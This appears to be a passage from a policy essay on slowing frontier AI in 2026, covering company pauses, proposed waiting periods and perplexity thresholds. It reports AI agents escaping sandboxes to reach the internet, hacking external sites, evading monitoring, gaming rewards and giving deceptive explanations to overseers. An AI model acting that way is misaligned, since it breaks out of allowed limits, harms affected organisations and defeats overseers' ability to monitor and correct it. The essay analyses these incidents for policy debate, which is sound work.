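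The three jobs don't depend equally on new models. Securing infrastructure mostly requires wider use of existing models, and Pachocki himself says there is a narrow window to do this with "the best available models". GPT-6 Astra can already find unknown flaws in hardened software, but somebody has to write and install the fixes. A hospital that hasn't installed last year's updates gains nothing when a smarter model finds another flaw. Some weaknesses can be fixed without AI. Parrack mentions agents that took census data with access keys they had found online, and the owners could have replaced those keys in minutes.

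Stopping an agent in real time is harder with an older model, because a defending model much weaker than the attacker may not recognise what it is doing. Running more defenders can make up for some of this, and Parrack calculates that the American advantage in computing power would be enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. That should help with watching many systems at once, but less with a subtle method of attack that every copy of the defending model overlooks.

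The case for new models is strongest where the protection doesn't exist yet, such as a treatment for an engineered virus. Even there, a good deal can start without waiting for another generation of AI. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends, for example, that Congress and federal agencies invest in biosecurity and cybersecurity. A model that can design a treatment may also help someone design the virus. Amodei accepts that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than hacking because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. In biology, a more capable model could therefore easily help attackers more than defenders, unless its developer can restrict who uses it.

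Whether a new model makes software safer depends largely on how long defenders have it before attackers get an equally good one. If a new model finds 100 serious flaws in a widely used program, and the program's owners can fix ten a week, 50 flaws will still be open if attackers get a comparable model after five weeks, and none if they get it after ten. A smarter model doesn't improve these figures unless it also speeds up repairs, and it may worsen them by finding more flaws than the owners can fix.

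If attackers had only Chinese models, defenders with the best American ones would have a head start of about seven months. Pachocki's argument is persuasive here because if American companies stopped and Chinese ones didn't, that head start would shrink, and defenders would eventually face models as good as their own. This is a reason to stay somewhat ahead of likely attackers, which may take much less than developing models at full speed. The threat would also grow more slowly if all developers slowed down together.

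The attackers of 2026 weren't all using weaker models, though, since some were OpenAI's own agents. Parrack says that, besides the Hugging Face attack, these agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. He also says that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity. Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte* criticises OpenAI for building the problem and then offering to solve it. This is harsh on Pachocki, who also wants slowdowns and outside enforcement, but each more capable model does add to the danger that the next one is supposed to defend against.

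Pachocki's argument also requires the defensive AI to be "aligned". A defensive AI needs extensive access to whatever it protects, so one that misbehaves could do more damage than the intruder it was meant to stop. Since Pachocki thinks alignment is unsolved, he can't use defence to justify unconditional scaling, and he writes that the need for defensive systems must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

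### Opposition to slowing down

President Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks China would rapidly catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to TechRadar. His position is reasonable, since nobody knows exactly how large the American lead is, a country that lost it might not get it back, and Beijing publicly dismissed the September calls for pacing. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that limits adopted by one country or company will be hard to maintain until the United States, China and the main laboratories negotiate together.

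Those who refuse to slow down can still accept some safeguards. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls and outside auditing.

His case is weaker on how to protect the lead. NDTV reports that his administration has been open to selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, although Beijing has avoided buying them, and has held back from tougher action against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. One reason is that China could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. On IFP's figures, a sixteenfold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, so China would gain a little over three months each time it doubled its computing power relative to America's. He might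 do more to protect the lead by keeping chips from China than by refusing to slow down.

Going at full speed can also cause delays. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might be just as fast.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, a company should hold back a model when it finds a problem with it and otherwise carry on. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that this can work. But the Hugging Face attack showed that delaying a release doesn't protect anyone from a model still in training or testing.

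Other opponents suspect that safety rules would mainly protect the companies asking for them. Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's September essay for a marketing ploy before Anthropic sells shares to the public. Rules can favour big companies. A testing programme that costs $50 million would be a negligible expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue but would bankrupt most start-ups. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone also keeps the leaders in front. Amodei says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that it would give frontier developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

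He addresses the problem of cost by proposing mandatory testing only for models above a threshold of computing power. This is fairly convincing, since a company that can afford to train such a model can usually afford to have it tested. Whether a rule would freeze the companies' rankings depends on how it works. If all companies must cut their research by the same proportion, the leaders stay ahead. But if the limit applies only to models above a certain level of capability, the leaders reach it first and their competitors can catch up while they wait, so the rule holds back Anthropic and OpenAI the most. Opponents have better grounds for suspicion when the leading companies write the standards or ask for bans on distillation, which would protect their revenue whether or not the bans made anyone safer.

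## Pauses, speed limits and how much time is needed

Anyone who writes a rule to hold back the leading AI companies has to decide how long it should last. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work in 2026, usually for days or weeks. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, while Lifland thinks that research needs many years.

### What the companies held back

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early signs that GPT-6 Astra was dangerously good at hacking. In August the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Help Net Security reports that it also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that could execute code or reach the internet, then assessed tasks individually before letting them resume. OpenAI kept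 its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment". It restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause.

On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training exploited a fault in the network configuration and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from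 being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks over the summer, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It later moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better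 at detecting misuse.

Tech Trenches points out that outsiders saw neither the original November date nor any evidence of when pretraining will begin. Anthropic had also told prospective investors in October that it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month, so the news at the end of November was partly old. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did delay something, because false statements in a share prospectus carry legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

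### Limiting scaling or interrupting it

Poor understanding limits scaling if a company can't continue until it has learned something new. Most of the pauses of 2026 only interrupted scaling, because the companies could repair a fault and carry on as before.

OpenAI ended its September pause after repairing its containment, which should stop a model from reaching the internet but doesn't explain why the model tried. In August the company had made its largest run depend on "more evidence" about alignment, but almost any encouraging result from a smaller run could meet that condition, and OpenAI judged for itself when it had enough. It paused twice and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but still released two flagship models between early September and late November.

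Some signs point to a more lasting limit. In November OpenAI wrote that it now requires safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that these requirements slow its releases. A permanent requirement slows the company down with every model, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Anthropic's delay is also unusual because no accident forced it. If Anthropic extends the delay in January because it still doesn't trust its alignment methods, that would be the best evidence so far that a lack of understanding can hold scaling back. If pretraining starts on schedule, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the methods improved enough or six weeks was as long as the company was willing to wait.

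### What the companies' staff want

At least 1,100 AI workers signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, asking for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought almost all of them wanted better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence in 2027. Another commentator saw plenty of overlap between the views of the letter's supporters and opponents, but had no idea how anyone would measure a speed limit.

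By late November, some of the insiders who spoke to Axios wanted training to stop. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that Axios described two main worries. One was that reinforcement learning can teach advanced models to game their rewards and get around restrictions. The other was that the most capable internal models increasingly hide their reasoning and give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes one researcher telling Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

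These people have seen models that outsiders haven't, which gives their alarm some weight. But they are anonymous, and others in the group thought the problems could be fixed. Outsiders can't tell whether those who want a halt are a handful or a large minority. The July letter has far more supporters, but they are asking for much less.

Anthropic and OpenAI both told Axios that they might slow down, but neither agreed to stop training. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases.

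### What a delay is worth

Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, about the rate Anthropic gave in June. If progress stops for *d* months and then resumes at the same rate, the tasks that models can complete at any later date will be shorter by a factor of 2^(*d*/4) than they would have been without the pause.

| Delay to progress | Factor |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.08 |
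| 6 weeks | 1.3 |
| 90 days | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 8 |
| 2 years | 64 |

If models would otherwise manage 40-hour tasks by a certain date, a six-week delay would mean they manage tasks of about 31 hours on that date, and a one-year delay would mean tasks of five hours. A six-week delay can therefore greatly affect a company's market position while making very little difference to safety.

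Even the factor of 1.3 probably overstates the effect of Anthropic's delay. The company delayed a training run but didn't stop its research, so it can start the run with better methods than it had in November. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. With the same four-month doubling time, three days corresponds to growth of less than 2%.

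A waiting period slows research. Under Amodei's proposal, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until 60 to 90 days had passed, and an agency could lengthen the wait. He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each new model makes research twice as fast as its predecessor did, researchers who spend a 90-day wait working with the old model do what would have taken 45 days with the new one, so they lose 45 days with every generation. If the new model speeds up research by only 10%, they lose about eight days. The rule therefore causes little delay while AI contributes little to its own development, but would cause much more under rapid recursive self-improvement.

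Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if developers kept to it throughout. These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that the rule covers every small improvement. If it covered only models that are "significantly" better than the one before, a company could make ten 5% improvements in a row, for a total gain of 63%, without waiting. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its waiting period.

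On these estimates, the speed limit Amodei asks Congress for would gain less than half of the one-year minimum he gives. The rest would have to come from other measures.

### Who would slow AI down, and when

Amodei's legislation has five parts. Three would give outsiders better information: compulsory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and embedded evaluators. The fourth is the waiting period, and the fifth is pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless their developers have made corresponding improvements in safety and security. He would let states pass stricter laws, and complying with the federal law would not protect a company from being sued for negligence, as Mowshowitz reports with approval.

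Altman and Brockman also want thresholds, but they would have the companies agree on them. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that an AI far beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned. They therefore want a limit on how far AI can exceed people, which could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. This reason for restraint differs from Pachocki's and would still apply if developers solved alignment. However, Altman expects monitorability and alignment to restrict progress first, according to his post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

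The plan gives governments no specific role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan doesn't state where the first limit would be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Westover wants stopgap restrictions now and offers several versions. One would let developers use only models at least six months old for AI research, and another would let them use only models made before February 2026. The fixed date would become stricter every month, while the six-month lag would move forward with the technology. A third version would cap the computing power companies use for AI research at zero or at 10% of its end-of-2026 level. Lifland also prefers such a cap to Amodei's thresholds.

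During the stopgap, Westover would have the United States seek an international ban like the one MIRI proposes, lasting until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. If negotiations failed, he would have it sabotage China's AI development to gain time. The sabotage could itself be dangerous, and Chinese officials who knew of the plan would have little reason to trust the negotiations.

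| Proposal | What triggers the slowdown | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | a significantly more capable model | Congress, with an agency able to extend it | 60 to 90 days for each model, at first |
| OpenAI's common limits | reaching an agreed capability threshold | the developers together | until they show sufficient safeguards |
| Westover's stopgap | nothing further, since it starts at once | the US government | until a longer-term plan replaces it |
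| MIRI's halt | an international agreement | governments | until a science of safe development exists |

OpenAI's plan depends most on measurement, because developers continue at full speed until a test shows they have reached the threshold. Under Westover's stopgap, a bad test could not let a dangerous model through, but companies might wait months when they could safely have continued.

### Perplexity as a common measure

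In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes a measure for these thresholds. He reports log-perplexity, the average prediction error on text the model did not see in training. A score of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 37%.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and on what they must achieve before anyone goes past it, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

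The measure has advantages. Developers can calculate it for any pretrained model, and it doesn't depend on how much of the work AI did. Pachocki fears that AI could discover a rapid series of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. A perplexity limit would cover these improvements, but a limit on computing power might not. Perplexity is also relevant to monitoring, because models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down.

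But perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and written reasoning. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. Companies that reached a perplexity limit would also have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewarded OpenAI's agents for breaking out of bounds. Other evaluations would have to measure what models gain after pretraining.

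Companies also can't easily compare their scores, because they test on different text and divide it into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 120. If one company divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 120, their models score 0.8 and 1.0 per token. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would solve that problem, but the companies would still need a shared text that none of them had trained on.

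Another difficulty is that no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If that score is 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 cuts more than a third of the error that models could still remove, but if it is 0.3, the same fall cuts only 13%. The limit could therefore be much closer to a large jump in ability than it appears from the scores.

Most importantly, the score doesn't show which abilities will appear at which level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody on Earth had predicted them, and Pachocki agrees that they were not clear in advance. A perplexity limit can therefore make companies stop together, but it can't show that they have stopped in time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date for one.

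### A year or two, or many years

Amodei's extra year or two would come before models reach "critical levels of capability". Lifland expects to need far longer because he doubts that people will soon know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about the goal. Amodei's September estimate is for a large reduction in risk, while Lifland's is for reducing risk to a very low level, which may require much more work. But in November Amodei also wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, so the difference in goals doesn't explain all of their disagreement.

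The rest of the dispute is about what kind of problem alignment is. If it is mostly a matter of faults that researchers can find in today's models and fix with careful work, another year or two of study will achieve a great deal. This is roughly Amodei's view, which Mowshowitz calls a belief in "operational excellence". If alignment requires a theory that doesn't exist yet, such as a satisfactory account of how trained values generalise, progress will depend on discoveries that nobody can schedule.

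Suppose each year of work has a fixed, independent chance of solving the problem. If that chance is 50%, the problem has a 75% chance of being solved within two years. If it is 10%, the chance within two years is only 19%, and reaching 90% takes about 22 years. Even at the optimistic rate of 50% a year, reducing the chance of failure to 1% takes almost seven years. Amodei could therefore be right that two years would greatly reduce the risk and still be wrong that a short slowdown could make it very small.

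Nobody has measured that yearly chance, but Amodei's own predictions suggest that two years might not be enough. He bet that a dependable scan of very advanced models would arrive in 2030 at the earliest. His forecast of a swarm that could take over the internet implies that models may become that dangerous in 2027, and an extra two years would move that to 2029. He could answer that AI has since begun to speed up research, or that developers can manage with less than a dependable scan. The first answer works only if AI speeds up safety work at least as much as capability work, and there is little evidence that it does.

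Lifland's estimate isn't much better supported. Researchers have sometimes solved problems that looked intractable, and a field only a few years old offers a poor basis for predicting how long it will take to mature. But underestimating the time needed would be harder to correct than overestimating it. A government that plans for a ten-year slowdown can end it early if researchers succeed in two. If it plans for two years and they need ten, it has to extend the slowdown by eight years after companies have already prepared to resume.

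### Objections to restraint

Joe Carlsmith calls the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it "capability restraint". He treats it as one of three protections, along with progress in safety techniques and the ability to evaluate risk. Restraint matters most when the other two are weak, as they are now, but there are serious objections to using it.

One objection to a pause is that it could make later progress more abrupt. If the computing power available to developers doubles every year, a company that stops training for two years can then quadruple the size of its next run in one step, and nobody will have studied the models it skipped. Anthropic's pretraining delay illustrates the problem. It had little effect because research continued and most of the lost time could be made up. This is a good argument against stopping only the largest training runs, but a weaker one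 against a cap on research computing, which also slows the discovery of better methods. A government could also require companies to resume in small steps, and companies would buy fewer chips if they expected a long slowdown, although they would still need many to serve their customers.

Restraint can also concentrate power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei's plan gives officials a kill switch without explaining how to constrain those officials, according to Freedom Bunker. He expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out competitors. Amodei wants a defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. This would help, though courts may struggle to review a technical judgement that even experts dispute. But racing also concentrates power, because a company that keeps its best model in-house and uses it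 to build the next one could pull far ahead of everyone else, with no official able to stop it. Le Pogam's objection is therefore a stronger reason to limit the regulator's discretion than to have no regulator. Westover's cap would leave officials less room for favouritism than judging each model individually.

A longer slowdown forgoes more of AI's benefits. Amodei, who believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means six million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, that equals the expected loss from a 0.075% chance that everyone dies. Counting only people now alive, a one-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than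 0.075 percentage points. A ten-year delay has to lower it by more than 0.75 points, so the lost benefits are a stronger objection to Lifland's plan than to Amodei's. Someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely will reject both plans.

This calculation probably overstates the harm of a slowdown, because researchers could keep using existing models for medicine during it. It could also understate the harm, if a cure needs a model that nobody has built.

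Enforcement may be the hardest problem. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI in June, it said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed down, according to Scientific American. It offered agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose template. But inspectors can count missiles, whereas a company can break a waiting period by giving a few researchers access to a new model. An evaluator inside the company might notice this in its computer logs, if allowed to see all of them.

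A cap on research computing would give inspectors more physical evidence to check, since data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. But the same chips can serve customers by day and run experiments at night, so inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing. Companies also keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a fixed cap would restrain them less each year.

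So far, each company's restraint has applied only to itself. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next training run. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".
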